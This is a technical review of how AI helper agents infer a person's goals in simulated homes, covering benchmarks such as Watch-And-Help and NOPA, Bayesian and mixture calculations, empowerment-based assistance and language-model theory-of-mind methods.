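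They compared it with two helpers that used reinforcement learning, in which a network learns from rewards by trial and error. In the first, a network chose the predicate and a planner worked out the actions. This helped effectively, though planning at both levels worked better. In the second, networks did both jobs, and the helper was no more useful than one that acted at random. It had the goal and usually picked up the right object, but it then failed to put the object in the right place, so it couldn't finish the subgoal.

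The planner did better still when Puig and colleagues gave it the true goal. But this version also had access to the main agent's plan. It could skip whatever the main agent was about to do next, so the two were less likely to go after the same fork. The difference therefore doesn't isolate the effect of errors in recognising the goal.

A helper that acted at random occasionally saved time. In one example from Puig and colleagues, the main agent is looking for wine and the helper opens a cabinet with a bottle inside. Over the whole test set, however, the random helper made no significant difference. A useful action can also mislead the main agent. In another example, the helper takes an apple out of a cabinet, and the main agent goes back to the cabinet for it, falsely believing it is still there. A person has the same kind of false belief when a robot moves a cup behind their back.

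On the second test set, where goals mixed two activities, the recogniser's precision fell to 0.68 and its recall to 0.64. Puig and colleagues think it had overfitted to the combinations in its training data. If no training demonstration included both putting apples in the fridge and putting plates in the dishwasher, the network may treat the first as evidence against the second. Such combinations are common in real kitchens, so this is probably the more relevant result.

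The main agent completed 95.4 per cent of these tasks alone but 88.6 per cent with the planning helper, even though the average speedup was 21 per cent. This could happen if the helper shortens most tasks but makes a few impossible to finish in time.

The benchmark's combined score penalizes failure much more than it rewards speed. A task earns one point if it is finished and loses 0.004 points for each step. One that takes 100 steps scores 0.60, one that takes 80 scores 0.68, and one that runs out of time scores −1. If a helper typically cut 100 steps to 80, it would need 20 such successes to make up for causing one task to fail. A person might weigh speed and failure differently, but an average speedup leaves out the failed tasks, which would annoy them most.

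### Why a capable helper with a wrong goal does harm

Puig and colleagues gave the planning helper goals chosen at random to see what happens when recognition fails completely. The helper became counterproductive, often undoing what the main agent had done. The two agents' goals conflicted in 40 per cent of all episodes, and in 65 per cent of those where the main agent was putting away groceries or preparing a meal.

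The overlap between activities probably explains why food caused the most trouble. All seven groceries can also go on the dinner table as part of a meal, and five of them can go on the coffee table as a snack. Plates, forks and glasses have only two possible destinations. A helper with a randomly chosen goal is therefore more likely to put an apple in the wrong place than a fork.

A wrongly inferred goal is harmful because the helper is competent at pursuing it. A helper that acts at random may pick up a wine glass, but it is unlikely to carry it to the dishwasher and won't do so repeatedly. The planner finds the glass wherever it is and moves it every time. In one episode, the helper wrongly inferred that the wine glass belonged in the dishwasher, when the main agent needed it on the dinner table. The main agent kept fetching it back, the helper kept taking it away, and neither did anything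 else until time ran out.

A wrong inference can be much worse than no inference. If the helper misses a predicate, the person has to do that part alone, as they would have done anyway. If it adds a predicate about an object the person doesn't need, such as an extra cupcake in the fridge, it wastes its own time. It does more harm when it gives an object the person does need, such as a wine glass, the wrong destination. These last two errors lower precision equally, so two recognisers with the same precision could differ a great deal in how much harm they do.

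Part of the problem is that the helper's inferred goal is fixed once the demonstration ends. When someone takes a glass back out of the dishwasher and returns it to the table, this is excellent evidence about what they want, but the helper doesn't use it to revise the goal. Puig and colleagues recommend adjusting the inferred goal during the task, which *NOPA* (2023) later made into a challenge of its own. A later version of the benchmark, which *From Assumptions to Actions* (2026) uses, removes the need to infer the goal by giving both agents the same one and letting them send each other messages.

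### Trials with people

Six people first did 30 of the test tasks alone. They controlled the main agent by clicking on visible objects and choosing actions from a menu. They were slightly more efficient than the simulated person, but the difference was not significant.

In a second experiment, 12 people worked on the same tasks with a helper, for 90 trials in all. The helper was the planner with inferred goals, the hybrid with inferred goals, or the planner with random goals. After each trial, the participants rated from one to seven how much the helper knew about the goal, how helpful it was and how much they would trust it to do its job. The three helpers ranked in the same order as with the simulated person, and the participants' ratings agreed with the measured performance.

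The main difference was that real players coped better than the simulated person with a helper that had the wrong goal. In the dispute over the wine glass, a real player noticed the conflict, left the glass until everything else was on the table, and then went back for it, which the simulated person couldn't do. With the random-goal helper, real players completed more tasks in time and had significantly higher scores.

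This trick worked partly because the benchmark ends a task the moment all its predicates are true, so the glass only had to be on the table for an instant. It would fail in a real home, because the helper would take the glass away again before dinner.

For the two helpers with inferred goals, Puig and colleagues found no significant difference between helping real and simulated people, and they conclude that the simulated person is in general an adequate substitute. That conclusion is reasonable for comparing helpers, but a test with 30 tasks could easily miss a moderate difference, and the *p*-value for the planner was 0.10. The one significant difference arose when the helper was wrong, which is when a person's reaction matters most.

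The participants also received their goals, with instructions to finish as fast as possible. A planner generated the demonstrations, as Puig and colleagues explain in the notes to their code. So real people judged the help, but nobody tested whether the recogniser could infer a goal from a real person's behaviour.

### One next-action network for each activity

The recogniser in Watch-And-Help infers the goal only at the end of the demonstration and gives no measure of uncertainty. In *Inferring Human Intentions from Predicted Action Probabilities*, Shi, Bürkner and Bulling (2024) used the same demonstrations to try to infer the intention earlier and with a measure of uncertainty. They treat the activity as the intention and don't infer the individual predicates. A helper using their method could therefore learn that someone is loading the dishwasher, but not which dishes to bring.

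They trained a separate neural network for each activity to predict the next action from the actions so far. One network was trained only on people putting groceries in the fridge, and another only on people loading the dishwasher. They then ran each new sequence through all the networks, and each network gave a probability for what the person did next. If the person opens the fridge, the grocery network might give that action a probability of 0.30 and the dishwasher network 0.02 (these numbers are invented).

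These probabilities can serve as the likelihoods in Bayes' rule, replacing those that inverse planning gets from a roughly rational planner. Since each network takes earlier actions into account, picking up a second fork adds less evidence than picking up the first.

The second step combines the probabilities into a weight for each activity. Shi and colleagues start from a flat prior, under which every set of weights that adds up to one is equally likely. They then use *Markov chain Monte Carlo*, a method that draws thousands of possible sets of weights in proportion to their posterior probability. The average of the draws is the estimate, and their spread shows how uncertain it is.

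They tested only three of the five activities: putting things in the fridge, loading the dishwasher and reading with a snack. The demonstrations don't belong to different people, so they invented 92 users and assigned sequences to them at random. Differences between these users therefore don't show how people vary.

For most users, the correct activity had the highest weight, though sometimes by a small margin. For one user who was filling the fridge, the weights were 0.43 for the fridge and 0.39 for the dishwasher. For two users who were reading, the fridge had a slightly higher weight than reading. This mistake makes sense because all five snacks can also go in the fridge.

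Loading the dishwasher was the hardest activity to identify. It usually ranked first, but it led reading by only about 0.1 for seven users, and the gap was under 0.07 for nine others. Shi and colleagues attribute this to noisier sequences, with fewer actions as distinctive as opening the fridge. Shared objects can't explain it, since neither of the other two activities involves plates, forks or glasses. The test left out setting the table, which uses exactly the same objects as loading the dishwasher and is the activity most easily confused with it. It also left out preparing a meal, which uses only food that also appears in the fridge activity. Distinguishing between all the activities would probably be much harder.

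The most useful result for a helper is that, by 20 per cent of the way through a sequence, the correct activity already had a clearly higher weight on average. Shi and colleagues found this for all three activities when they repeated the inference with the first 10 per cent of each sequence, then 20 per cent, and so on. The uncertainty at 20 per cent was still large, and because the weights are averages over users, they don't show how often the leading activity was wrong for a particular sequence. A helper also couldn't tell when it had seen 20 per cent, because it wouldn't know how long the sequence would be.

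A second test used recordings of 16 real people formatting text with a keyboard and mouse according to seven rules, such as making the title bold. The networks learned from 11 of them. For each of the other five, the networks gave the right rule the highest weight, although for one person that weight was only 0.41, with 0.27 on another rule. The actions are few and closely tied to the rules, so this is an easier problem than a kitchen task, but it shows that the method can work on people it wasn't trained on.

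### Mixing proportions and a single intention

Weights such as 0.43 and 0.39 seem surprisingly inconclusive for a complete sequence of actions. This is partly because the networks' predictions are weak, and partly because the second step estimates something other than what a helper would want to know.

In the mixture model for sorting people into groups, each whole sequence comes from one hidden group. In the model of Shi and colleagues, each separate action comes from the mixture:

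P(action) = *w*₁ × P(action | activity 1) + *w*₂ × P(action | activity 2) + *w*₃ × P(action | activity 3)

The weights are therefore *mixing proportions*. A weight of 0.7 for the dishwasher means the sequence looks as if 70 per cent of it came from the dishwasher network and the rest from the others, not that the person is loading the dishwasher with probability 0.7.

The three actions from the worked example of Bayes' rule show how large the difference can be. Each has a probability of 0.8 if the person is laying the table and 0.2 if they are washing up. If all three actions serve the same goal, and the two goals are equally likely beforehand, the posterior probability that the person is laying the table is 0.985.

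Now let *w* be the proportion of table-laying. Each action has a probability of 0.8*w* + 0.2(1 − *w*), which simplifies to 0.2 + 0.6*w*, so all three have a probability of (0.2 + 0.6*w*)³. This is 0.512 when *w* is 1, but still 0.314 when *w* is 0.8. A person who mixes four parts table-laying with one part washing up would produce these actions more than half as often as someone who only lays the table, and the calculation can't rule that person out. With a flat prior, the average weight is

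∫ *w*(0.2 + 0.6*w*)³ d*w* ÷ ∫ (0.2 + 0.6*w*)³ d*w* ≈ 0.74

where both integrals run from 0 to 1. The table extends the example to other sequences. An action that fits washing up has the two probabilities the other way round.

| Actions observed | Average weight of table-laying | Posterior if one goal explains everything |
|---|---|---|
| One that fits table-laying | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| Two | 0.68 | 0.94 |
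| Three | 0.74 | 0.985 |
| Ten | 0.89 | 0.999999 |
| Four, and one that fits washing up | 0.72 | 0.985 |

The weight would need about 85 consecutive actions of this kind to reach 0.985. The last row shows why it grows so slowly. If there is a single goal, the odd action is weak evidence against it and cancels one of the other four, whereas in the mixture it suggests that the person is doing some washing up.

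With three activities, the limit is stricter. Even if every action were impossible under the other two activities, the average weight after *n* actions could be at most (*n* + 1) ÷ (*n* + 3), which is 0.50 after one action and 0.75 after five. The calculation itself therefore causes some of the uncertainty that Shi and colleagues found early in the sequences, and better networks would not remove it.

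Statisticians make the same distinction when choosing between scientific models. Minka (2002), in *Bayesian model averaging is not model combination*, calls the single-source calculation "soft model selection" because it assumes that one model produced all the data and expresses uncertainty about which one. *Testing hypotheses via a mixture estimation model* (2014) recommends mixture weights as a measure of support for each model, but warns that they can't be used as the models' posterior probabilities. Given enough data from one model, though, that model's weight approaches 1 and the others approach 0.

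A helper that used the weight in place of the posterior would wait too long. In the earlier example where a wrong guess wastes 100 seconds, the threshold for fetching the plates was about 0.83. The posterior passes it after two actions, but the weight takes six, by which time the person may have fetched the plates.

The helper could choose a single activity without sampling or new networks. For each of the three networks, it would multiply the probabilities the network gave to the observed actions, then divide each product by the sum of all three. This would have suited Shi and colleagues' data, because they labelled every sequence with one activity, but they didn't compare the two calculations.

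Multiplying has its own weakness, because it relies on the networks' probabilities being accurate. Suppose the dishwasher network has never seen anyone stop to open a window and gives that action a probability of 0.0001, while another network gives it 0.01. One irrelevant action then shifts the odds by a factor of 100, as much as three or four of the telling actions in the example. The same action can distort the mixture's result far less, because a different activity can account for that action without having to account for the whole sequence. The mixture also better describes someone who puts away the groceries and loads the dishwasher in the same few minutes, the case that the recogniser in Watch-And-Help failed on. Weights near 0.5 would be right for such a person, whereas a calculation that had to choose one activity could give it nearly all the probability.

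## Inferring the goal and helping at the same time

In Watch-And-Help, the helper sees a complete demonstration before it starts helping. A robot at home would usually have to infer the goal while the person was working towards it, and the longer it watched, the less work would be left to share.

Suppose the helper works as fast as the person and the two can divide the remaining work evenly. If the helper starts after a fraction *f* of the task, the speedup is (1 − *f*) ÷ (1 + *f*). This is 67 per cent if the helper starts a fifth of the way through, 33 per cent if it starts halfway, and 11 per cent if it starts after four-fifths.

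A helper that starts early has less evidence and is more likely to choose the wrong goal. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) warn in *MindZero* of large penalties when a helper works towards a wrong goal and later switches to another.

### Guessing where a partner is going

Guessing early can be worthwhile even when many of the guesses are wrong. Liu, Hamrick and colleagues (2016), in *Goal Inference Improves Objective and Perceived Performance in Human-Robot Collaboration*, tested this with an online game in which a participant and a virtual robot had to complete five or six jobs at different points on the screen. Either could do some of the jobs alone, but the others needed both to be there together. The participant clicked on a job to send their avatar to it, but couldn't tell the robot which job they had chosen.

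Each participant worked with three robots. The *fixed* robot divided up the jobs at the start and changed its plan only when the plan failed. The *reactive* robot made a new plan whenever the participant reached a job, and the *predictive* robot did so while the participant was still on the way.

For half the participants, the predictive robot received their choice of job as soon as they clicked. For the other half, it had to infer the job from the avatar's movement. It used Bayes' rule with a softmax likelihood that made a step more probable the closer it brought the avatar to the job. The avatar's curved path made its first steps misleading. The robot inferred the wrong job 27 per cent of the time on average, and 41 per cent of the time in the hardest layout.

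The analysis covered 196 people, who each played 45 rounds. The table compares the two predictive robots with the reactive one.

| Difference from the reactive robot | Predictive robot that knew the job | Predictive robot that inferred it |
|---|---|---|
| Time saved per round | 0.69 s | 0.47 s |
| Extra jobs the robot did alone, out of 39 | 2.3 | 4.0 |
| Participants' ratings, on a seven-point scale | +1.44 | +0.91 |

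The robot that inferred the job kept about two-thirds of the time saving, although it was wrong more than a quarter of the time. The reactive robot was 0.52 seconds faster than the fixed one. Doing more jobs didn't necessarily mean helping better. Liu and colleagues suspect the inferring robot did more because it sometimes mispredicted where the participant was heading and took a job the participant had already chosen or could have done.

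Wrong guesses did little harm in the game. The robot walked a little way in the wrong direction, then replanned at the next step, and nobody had to undo anything. In a kitchen, a wrong guess can leave a wine glass in the dishwasher, so a household helper needs to estimate how uncertain its guess is before it acts. The size of the saving also depends on the layouts. From 104 random layouts, the researchers chose 15 in which they expected the predictive and reactive robots to perform very differently, including some that favoured each.

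### Keeping 20 guesses at once

*NOPA*, by four of the Watch-And-Help researchers, introduces a benchmark called Online Watch-And-Help. It removes the demonstration, so the helper has to infer the goal from the main agent's actions as they happen. The goals still come from five household activities, but the objects and destinations differ slightly. There are 315 possible goals for loading the dishwasher, 315 for filling the fridge, 18 for preparing a meal, 12 for setting the table and one for getting snacks. The new benchmark is easier than Watch-And-Help in one respect, because both agents can see the whole home, so neither can have a false belief about where something is.

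Planning for all 661 goals at every step would be slow, so the helper uses particle filtering, as Zhi-Xuan and colleagues did, and keeps only a limited number of guesses about the goal, called particles. If 12 out of 20 particles include a plate on the kitchen table, the helper estimates a 0.6 probability that this condition is part of the goal.

The helper goes through the following loop:

1. A neural network compares the home as it is now with the home at the start, and proposes 20 goals. It draws them at random according to how likely it considers them, so a likely goal can appear several times.
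2. For each proposed goal, a planner predicts what the main agent would do over the next 15 steps. The goal and the predicted plan together make one particle.
3. When the main agent acts, the helper drops every particle whose plan doesn't include that action.
4. If no particles remain, or 15 steps have passed, the network proposes 20 new goals.

For example, suppose that of 20 proposals, nine involve setting the kitchen table, six the coffee table, and five filling the fridge. The main agent picks up a fork. None of the fridge proposals include a fork, so those five are ruled out, and the probability of the kitchen table rises from 9/20 (0.45) to 9/15 (0.60).

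This is a crude form of inverse planning because it either keeps a particle or discards it, whereas reweighting would make a goal less probable after an unlikely action without ruling it out. If a person stops to open a window, the method may discard all 20 particles at once, including those with the right goal.

Drawing new proposals allows the helper to recover, but it also loses some of the evidence. The network receives only the first and current states of the home, because the researchers trained it on a main agent working alone and a helper's contributions would make the sequence of changes unlike those in its training. But if the main agent opens the fridge, looks inside and closes it, the home looks the same. The next 20 proposals may therefore include goals that this action had made unlikely. The proposals can also miss a goal by chance. If a goal has a probability of 0.05, 20 draws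 will miss it about 36 per cent of the time.

### What a subgoal is worth

The helper doesn't have to settle on a complete goal before it acts. It considers single conditions, such as a plate being on the kitchen table, and gives each one a value:

value = *p* × (steps saved) − (helper's steps) − 5 × (added disturbance)

Here *p* is the share of particles in which the condition appears, either in the final goal or at some point in the predicted plan. The steps saved are the number the main agent would need to bring about the condition, minus the number the helper would need, or zero if the helper is slower. The disturbance measures how much further the home would be from its original state. The helper picks the condition with the highest value, takes one step towards it, and repeats the process.

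Suppose the main agent would take 30 steps to put a plate on the table and the helper would take 8, a saving of 22 steps. Ignoring disturbance, the value is 0.9 × 22 − 8 = 11.8 if the probability is 0.9, but 0.3 × 22 − 8 = −1.4 if it is 0.3. The helper should act once the probability is above 8/22, or about 0.36. If moving the plate counts as one unit of disturbance, the threshold rises to 13/22, or about 0.59. A condition that is already true takes no steps and has a value of zero, so the helper can wait when every other option has a negative value.

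The disturbance term also rewards the helper for tidying up. If it has picked up a fork that nobody needs, returning the fork reduces the disturbance by one unit, which is worth 5. The helper will therefore put the fork back if this takes fewer than five steps and it has nothing better to do.

The helper can sometimes be useful before it knows the goal, because the conditions can come from the middle of a plan as well as its end. Suppose the plates go to the kitchen table in 12 particles and to the coffee table in the other eight. In all 20, the main agent has to hold a plate at some point. The table shows the values if the steps are as given, again leaving out disturbance.

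| Subgoal | Probability | Main agent's steps | Helper's steps | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Put a plate on the kitchen table | 0.6 | 15 | 5 | 1 |
| Put a plate on the coffee table | 0.4 | 15 | 5 | −1 |
| Hand the main agent a plate | 1.0 | 12 | 4 | 4 |

Handing the plate to the person saves fewer steps than putting it on the right table, but avoids the risk of putting it on the wrong one. With these numbers, putting it on the kitchen table is better only when the probability that the person wants it there is above 0.9. A real person would also need a free hand to take the plate, which the calculation doesn't include.

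More seriously, the formula subtracts the helper's own effort but not the time the person loses when the helper is wrong. Suppose the probability in the plate example is 0.6, and a misplaced plate takes the person 20 steps to find and bring back. The formula gives 0.6 × 22 − 8 − 5 = 0.2, so the helper acts. Replacing the fixed penalty of 5 for disturbance with the expected loss from a mistake gives 0.6 × 22 − 8 − 0.4 × 20 = −2.8, so the helper should wait.

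The helper is also more willing to start jobs that lie further ahead. The example used 30 steps for illustration, but in the version the researchers tested, the planner looked only 15 steps ahead and assumed that the main agent would take 100 steps to do anything that appeared only in the final goal. A job that takes the helper 8 steps then seems to save 92. Even with one unit of disturbance, the job is worth doing if just three of the 20 particles include it. This encourages the helper to work on something the main agent won't reach soon, which stops the two going after the same fork, but it also lets the helper act on weak evidence.

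### How well it worked

In one test, the main agent had to set the kitchen table for three people. At step 2 it walked towards the dishwasher, and the helper dropped the proposals that involved apples and salmon elsewhere in the room. At step 8 the main agent picked up a fork. The helper, which had done nothing until then, concluded that at least one person would be eating and went to get a plate. Two steps later, the main agent walked to the kitchen table, which showed where the place settings should go. The number of place settings became clear only gradually, so the helper avoided fetching too many.

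The full evaluation used 100 test tasks in two apartments that the network had not trained on. The method produced a higher speedup than every other helper that wasn't given the true goal. A helper that knew the goal had a speedup of 1.29. *NOPA* defines speedup in the usual way, so this would mean 129 per cent, with tasks taking less than half as long. Two equally fast workers usually need at least half the time one would take alone, so 1.29 may instead be the time without help divided by the time with help, which would make the speedup 29 per cent.

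The researchers also tested the method with parts removed or replaced. A helper that followed only the network's most probable goal did worse than one that kept several guesses, and the gap was larger when the network was trained on 300 recordings instead of 6,000. Keeping several guesses is therefore more useful when the guesses are worse. Zhang and colleagues kept this planner but used a small language model to propose the goals, and they found a similar benefit. The speedup was 19.1 per cent with several guesses and 10.3 per cent with one.

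When the helper didn't check its guesses against the main agent's actions, it took longer to reach an accurate inference and saved significantly less time. The network was also important. If all 661 goals were equally likely, 20 random draws would include the right one only 3 per cent of the time. Another version kept the same guesses but made a plan for each and took the most common first action. It also did worse than the full method, which suggests that the subgoal values added a benefit beyond that of accurate inference.

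Returning unneeded objects made little difference to speed, but a helper that didn't return them made 11.2 per cent more unnecessary changes to the home. These changes would probably matter more to a person than they do in the benchmark, since the person would have to clear up afterwards.

In most of these tests, the helper had an unrealistic advantage because it predicted the main agent's behaviour with the same kind of planner that controlled the main agent. Ten people therefore took the main agent's place in 40 trials covering ten of the test tasks. They worked alone or with a helper that used the full method, followed the most probable goal, or pursued a random goal. They didn't know which helper they had. The helpers ranked in the same order as before.

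The researchers found no significant difference between the full method's speedup with people and its speedup with the simulated main agent on the same ten tasks (*p* = 0.40). The two may still differ, because with so few tasks the 95 per cent confidence interval includes a true difference 3.6 times as large as the observed one, or one 1.6 times as large in the opposite direction. The trial is good evidence that the method can help people who behave differently from its planner, but it provides little information about how much of the benefit is lost when they do.

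*Assisting for Open-Ended Tasks* (2026) tested a related approach with real users. The method uses particle filtering to infer what someone wants while they steer a robot by remote control. It reduced the time people spent steering, and 11 of the 12 participants preferred it. Their complaints about two alternatives concerned control, which speedup doesn't measure. They said that one "kept interrupting by predicting the wrong goal" and that the other often resisted their inputs.

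*Assistance Without Interruption* (2026) measures how many steps the robot saves the person compared with doing the task alone, which is closer to what a person might care about. A robot that tidies up while the person rests could score well even if the task takes just as long. However, the simulated person follows a fixed script, so the benchmark can't show whether someone would change their plans because of the robot or get annoyed with it.

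### Helping without inferring a goal

All these helpers can be wrong about what the person wants, and a person may not want a machine to guess. A helper can instead make it easier for the person to do whatever they choose. If a heavy chair blocks the way to the fridge, the cupboard and the table, moving it will help with almost any meal.

Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020), in *AvE*, turned this idea into a method called *assistance via empowerment*. *Empowerment* measures how much a person's actions can affect what happens next. In a world without chance, it is the logarithm of the number of different situations the person could bring about within a set number of steps. More generally, it is

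empowerment = the maximum of *I*(actions; final state)

where *I* is the mutual information, or how much knowing the actions reduces uncertainty about the final state. The maximum is over all the ways the person could choose their actions, so the calculation doesn't depend on what they want.

In an example from Du and colleagues, a robot controls four doors. Door A is too small for the person, and doors C and D lead to the same place. If the person can otherwise only stay where they are, opening B and C gives them three possible places to be instead of one, which raises their empowerment from 0 to log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits. Opening A and D as well doesn't increase it further. A robot that tried to infer the person's destination might open only B when they wanted to go through C.

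The researchers compared the two approaches in a grid where heavy blocks trapped a simulated person. The helper could move the blocks but couldn't see where the person wanted to go. The table gives the results of 100 trials with the person in the middle of the grid and a block on each side. The average number of steps excludes failed trials.

| Helper | Person reached the goal | Average steps |
|---|---|---|
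| Chooses between two goals, one of them right | 100% | 2.57 |
| Chooses between two goals, both wrong | 55% | 3.30 |
| Treats every space as a possible goal | 50% | 2.27 |
| Increases empowerment | 100% | 4.80 |
| Knows the goal | 100% | 1.91 |

The helper that increased empowerment never failed, but the person took nearly twice as long as with a helper that had a short, correct list of goals. The inferring helpers failed when they put a block on top of the true goal. The person then stood next to it and waited, so the helper had no new movements to learn from, and neither acted again before time ran out. A better design could treat waiting as evidence. Still, the result shows that goal inference can fail badly when the list is wrong, and a household helper's list will often be wrong.

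Du and colleagues then tested the idea on 20 people playing Lunar Lander, a game in which a player uses thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. An AI copilot could override the player's inputs but couldn't see the flags. Calculating empowerment exactly would have been too slow, so the copilot simulated ten random sequences of actions and measured how widely the final positions varied. People landed successfully 33 per cent of the time when the copilot's reward included this measure, and 17 per cent when it didn't. They also thought the copilot with the measure made parts of the game easier.

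The copilot had mainly learned to keep the spacecraft stable, which helps wherever the player wants to land. Its training still depended partly on the goal, because its reward also included successful landings. When the researchers gave empowerment too much weight, the copilot kept the spacecraft hovering and prevented the player from landing. Landing is the point of the game, but it leaves the player with fewer options.

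### Why it did poorly in the simulated home

*NOPA* tested several helpers in Online Watch-And-Help, including one based on empowerment. Its speedup was low, and the researchers concluded that effective help requires inferring the goal. The test was not entirely fair to the original idea, which counts the situations that the main agent can reach. This helper instead drew 20 goals at random at each step, predicted a plan for each, and worked on the most common subgoal.

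A more faithful version might not have done much better. Nothing in these apartments traps the main agent, but it needs someone to share the work. Moving a plate from the cupboard to the table hardly changes the number of situations the agent can bring about, because the agent could move the plate there or back itself. Few kitchen jobs are useful for every goal. For example, a plate on the table gets in the way of someone loading the dishwasher.

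*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) reports better results in a kitchen. It replaces the maximum over all possible behaviour with *effective empowerment*, which measures how much a person's actions affect the future given how they actually behave. One learned model predicts future states from the current state and both partners' actions, and another predicts them without the person's action. The more the person's action improves the prediction, the more it affects the future, and the helper learns by trial and error to increase this effect.

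The researchers tested it in Overcooked with a simulated cook that had learned to imitate people. The table gives the average scores in three kitchen layouts.

| Layout | Effective empowerment | Inferring the reward | Du and colleagues' method | Random actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric Advantages | 72.0 | 60.3 | 36.7 | 59.4 |
| Coordination Ring | 8.4 | 6.0 | 5.7 | 6.0 |
| Cramped Room | 91.3 | 39.2 | 5.1 | 69.3 |

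In one game, the helper waited for the cook to put an onion in an empty pot and then added another, although a second pot was nearly full. Following the cook's lead gave the cook's action more effect. The comparison with inference is weak, however, because the method that inferred the reward did no better than random actions in two layouts and much worse in the third. A strong goal-inference helper might have outperformed all the methods tested.

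*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* also links empowerment to what a person wants. If the helper looks far enough ahead,

√(effective empowerment) ≤ (β ÷ *e*) × average reward

where β is the rationality parameter from the softmax and *e* is about 2.718. Raising empowerment therefore raises the minimum reward that the person can expect on average. But the proof assumes that their possible rewards are spread evenly over all states of the world. In a kitchen they aren't, since many people want forks on the table and almost nobody wants them in the fridge. Pursuing a goal can also mean giving up options. Once a cook has beaten the eggs, they can no longer boil them, and a helper that cared only about options might hide the whisk.

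### Options that nobody wants

*Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) proves that this problem can be arbitrarily large. In its example, a person has four possible goals and three steps in which to act. The helper can either give them control of seven switches unrelated to any of the goals or let them reach whichever goal they like.

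With the switches, the person has eight choices at each of three steps, since they can flip one of the seven or do nothing. This makes 8³, or 512, possible sequences, and an empowerment of 9 bits. With the other option, they can reach any of four goals at any of the three steps, or none of them, which makes 13 possibilities and an empowerment of 3.70 bits. A helper that maximises empowerment will choose the switches and leave every goal out of reach. Adding more switches increases the difference in empowerment between the two options.

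The alternative is to count only options that someone might want. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) measures a person's power by their ability to attain a wide range of possible goals, without trying to learn which one they have. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues analyse a measure of this kind:

power = log₂ of the sum, over all candidate goals, of (probability of reaching the goal if the person tried)^ζ

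The exponent ζ is at least 1, and a higher value favours goals the person can reach reliably. In the example, access to the goals gives log₂ 4, or 2, while the switches give minus infinity, so the helper makes the right choice. However, the designer has to supply the candidate goals, which brings back part of the problem empowerment was supposed to avoid. An incomplete list does less harm here than in goal inference because the helper doesn't commit to a single goal, but its objective still gives no weight to goals that aren't on the list.

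A home may also have several people in it. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) trained helpers to empower one person in simulated grids with a bystander. Compared with a reference helper, such as one that acted at random, the trained helper reduced the bystander's empowerment in 27 to 96 per cent of the grids, depending on the conditions. For example, it could move a box out of the person's way and into the bystander's. The rate varied widely with the helper's objective even in the same layout, so lack of space wasn't the only cause. Similarly, a home robot could clear the worktop for the cook by stacking everything in front of the fridge, blocking it for someone else.

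### Doing only the predictable part

The best evidence that empowerment can help real people comes from programming. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis, Myers and colleagues, 2025) addresses a common complaint that programmers accept a long passage from a coding assistant and then have to find and fix the part where it guessed wrong. The assistant in the paper writes only what is predictable and stops when the programmer has a decision to make.

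To train the assistant, the researchers took existing programs, cut each one off at a random point, and used a language model to calculate how probable the rest was. The assistant learned to write the longest continuation whose total probability was above a threshold, and then stop. In the trial with people, the threshold was 1 in 16. The researchers reasoned that predictable text gives a programmer little influence over the result, so the programmer loses little by leaving it to the assistant.

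Eighteen people used this assistant and an ordinary one that could write up to 20 tokens, or word fragments, at a time. Neither they nor the researcher knew which was which.

| | Trained to empower | Ordinary |
|---|---|---|
| Suggestions per person | 208 | 333 |
| Average length in characters | 43.6 | 82.2 |
| Share accepted | 8.08% | 6.18% |
| Characters deleted per accepted suggestion | 9.56 | 12.91 |
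| Share of people who preferred it | 78% | 22% |

People preferred the empowering assistant, which wrote less for them. They accepted about 17 of its suggestions, compared with 21 from the ordinary assistant. Some of this preference may be due to fewer and shorter interruptions, which a designer could achieve without any theory of empowerment. The participants were also solving short contest problems, where a wrong suggestion is easy to delete.

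Ellis and colleagues' method predicts what the person will do next and acts only when the prediction is fairly certain. They say it doesn't try to infer the person's goal, but this is close to inferring an immediate intention while leaving the final goal open. The helper that hands over a plate before it's clear which table the person will choose does much the same, although it does so by comparing 20 possible goals.

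## Language models that infer goals from household actions

The neural network in *NOPA* learned which household goals are likely from recordings labelled with the true goal. The larger training set had 6,000 of these recordings. A language model already contains much of this knowledge because people have written a lot about kitchens. It can rate three forks and three plates as a more likely goal than three forks and one plate, and putting an apple in the dishwasher as very unlikely. A designer can use this knowledge as the prior in Bayes' rule without recording anyone.

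A helper also needs to know how confident to be. In the earlier example of fetching a plate, it should act once the probability that the person wants the plate is above 0.36, and wait otherwise. Its probabilities should therefore start out favouring no goal, change when the person does something informative, and otherwise stay the same. Language models have been poor at this without further help. They can be helped by building a Bayesian calculation around the model, or by training the model to produce the result of that calculation directly.

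### Questions about someone looking for an object

Psychologists call the ability to work out what other people believe and want *theory of mind*. *MMToM-QA* (Jin, Wu and colleagues, 2024) introduced a benchmark that tests this ability with videos and written descriptions of a person looking for an object in a simulated home. Each question has two possible answers. According to the survey *Theory of Mind in Large Language Models* (2025), there are seven types of question, some about the person's beliefs and some about their goals.

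In one question, Mary walks from the bedroom towards the kitchen. The text lists what is in every room, including dish bowls in both the kitchen and the living room. The question is whether Mary, if she has been trying to get a dish bowl, thinks there is one in the kitchen. Her beliefs aren't in the list, but her route suggests that she does. This is easier than a helper's usual problem because her goal is given. A helper who only saw Mary walk to the kitchen would have to infer her goal and her belief together.

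Jin and colleagues found that large models still lacked robust theory of mind in 2024. GPT-4o, a leading model at the time, later scored 44 per cent on the 600-question test, where guessing would give 50. A score that low on so many questions is unlikely to be bad luck, so something in the questions probably misled the model.

### Inverse planning run by a language model

Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *AutoToM*, kept the structure of inverse planning and used a language model for every part that a programmer would normally write by hand. The method answers a question in five steps:

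1. The language model extracts what happened from the text, as a timeline of states and actions.
2. It chooses which hidden quantities matter, such as the person's goal or belief.
3. It proposes a few possible values for each one, and the method discards the unlikely ones.
4. It estimates the separate probabilities that Bayes' rule needs, such as how likely Mary would be to walk to the kitchen if she wanted a bowl and thought there was one there.
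5. An ordinary calculation combines these estimates into a posterior.

Suppose the language model estimates that Mary would walk to the kitchen with probability 0.9 if she thought there was a bowl there and 0.2 if she didn't (these numbers are invented). If the two beliefs are equally likely beforehand and she walks to the kitchen, the probability that she thinks there is a bowl there is 0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 0.2), or about 0.82. The language model only has to estimate how a person with a given goal and belief would act, which is closer to what people write about than the final probability is.

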